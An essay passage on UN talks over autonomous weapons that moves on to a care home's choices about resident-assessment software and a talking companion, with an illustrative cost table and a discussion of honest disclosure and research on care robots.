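Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats said the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which wanted rules, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared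 leaving with nothing.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both seem fair, since the experts now have an instrument to draft but the states most likely to use the weapons have promised nothing. The convention produced a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, but countries that wanted to ban landmines eventually gave up on consensus and wrote their own treaty. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same, although the United States never ratified the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

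It is unclear how far armies have already delegated strike decisions to machines. WGCU reports that humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza, but activists told the Los Angeles Times that drones able to strike independently have already been used to some extent in conflict zones.

### Design choices for a care home

A care home has far less power over people than an army, but it can use the same kind of profile. Suppose a home with 60 residents is considering two products. One uses care notes and motion sensor data to assign each resident to one of four levels, which determines how many hours of help she gets. The other is a talking companion for residents' rooms. The costs below are illustrative and assume staff time costs €25 an hour.

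| Design choice | What the home would do | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to be heard | A carer talks to each resident for half an hour before each quarterly assessment takes effect | 120 hours, or €3,000 |
| Categories people can dispute | Residents and families can see every label and ask a nurse to change it | €600 for 24 disputes of an hour each, and records that are harder to compare |
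| A reachable human | A named senior carer keeps an hour free every day for questions, and can change anyone's level | 365 hours, or €9,125 |
| Honest disclosure | The companion looks and sounds like a machine and never claims to be a person | Little money, but less comfort for some residents |
| Care work kept with people | The companion does not replace the half-hour of conversation that 20 residents have with staff each day | 3,650 hours, or €91,250 in savings that the home gives up |

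The conversation before an assessment matters because sensors record what people do but not why. The software might lower a woman's level because she walks around more at night, when a new medicine is making her go to the toilet more often and she is afraid of falling. A carer would probably learn this by talking with her for half an hour. A resident with advanced dementia may not be able to explain, so a relative or the carer who knows her best should speak for her. Unless the home hires someone, the 120 hours will be taken from other care.

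Labels cause problems when they present behaviour as a trait and leave out the reason for it. "Resists care" might describe a woman who refuses to let a man bathe her. If she can get the label changed to "wants a female carer", the home can solve the problem. But Huq's worry about appeals applies when staff hours are fixed, because any extra help a persistent family wins is taken from another resident. The nurse should therefore look at similar residents before changing a resident's level.

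Honest disclosure is the hardest choice to apply. A resident with dementia may mistake the companion for her daughter however often staff correct her, and each correction may upset her. The home should explain the device to her and her family before switching it on, make sure it answers truthfully if she asks what it is, and never let it imitate a relative. Staff need not interrupt every pleasant conversation to repeat the explanation. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that some residents will still get less comfort from the device if they are told the truth. That is a real loss, but avoiding it would mean deceiving the people least able to find out.

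The home should also check whether it needs a robotic companion at all. Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested a robotic seal with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities over ten weeks. Residents received the robot, the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or their usual care. The robot improved residents' mood compared with usual care, but it did better than the switched-off seal only at engaging their attention. A soft toy might provide much of the benefit at a much lower price. The trial did not compare the seal with extra time from a person, which is the comparison this home most needs.

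Machines do not necessarily give staff more time with residents. The anthropologist James Wright observed a trial of several robots in a Japanese care home and found that setting up and minding them took time that staff had previously spent with residents. The trial involved only one home and early machines, so newer ones might do better.

Care homes should have people provide care by default, but let residents choose a machine instead. A resident who hates having a stranger help her onto the toilet may find a machine more dignified, and the home should ask which she prefers. Homes should be slower to automate sitting with a dying resident or giving residents bad news, because much of the value lies in another person being there.

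The assessment software could increase human contact if it reduces paperwork. If it saves six hours of staff time a day, the home could cut jobs and save €54,750 a year, or give every resident six more minutes with a carer each day. Before buying the software, the manager should commit in writing to the extra six minutes, and should record how long staff spend with residents before and after it arrives.
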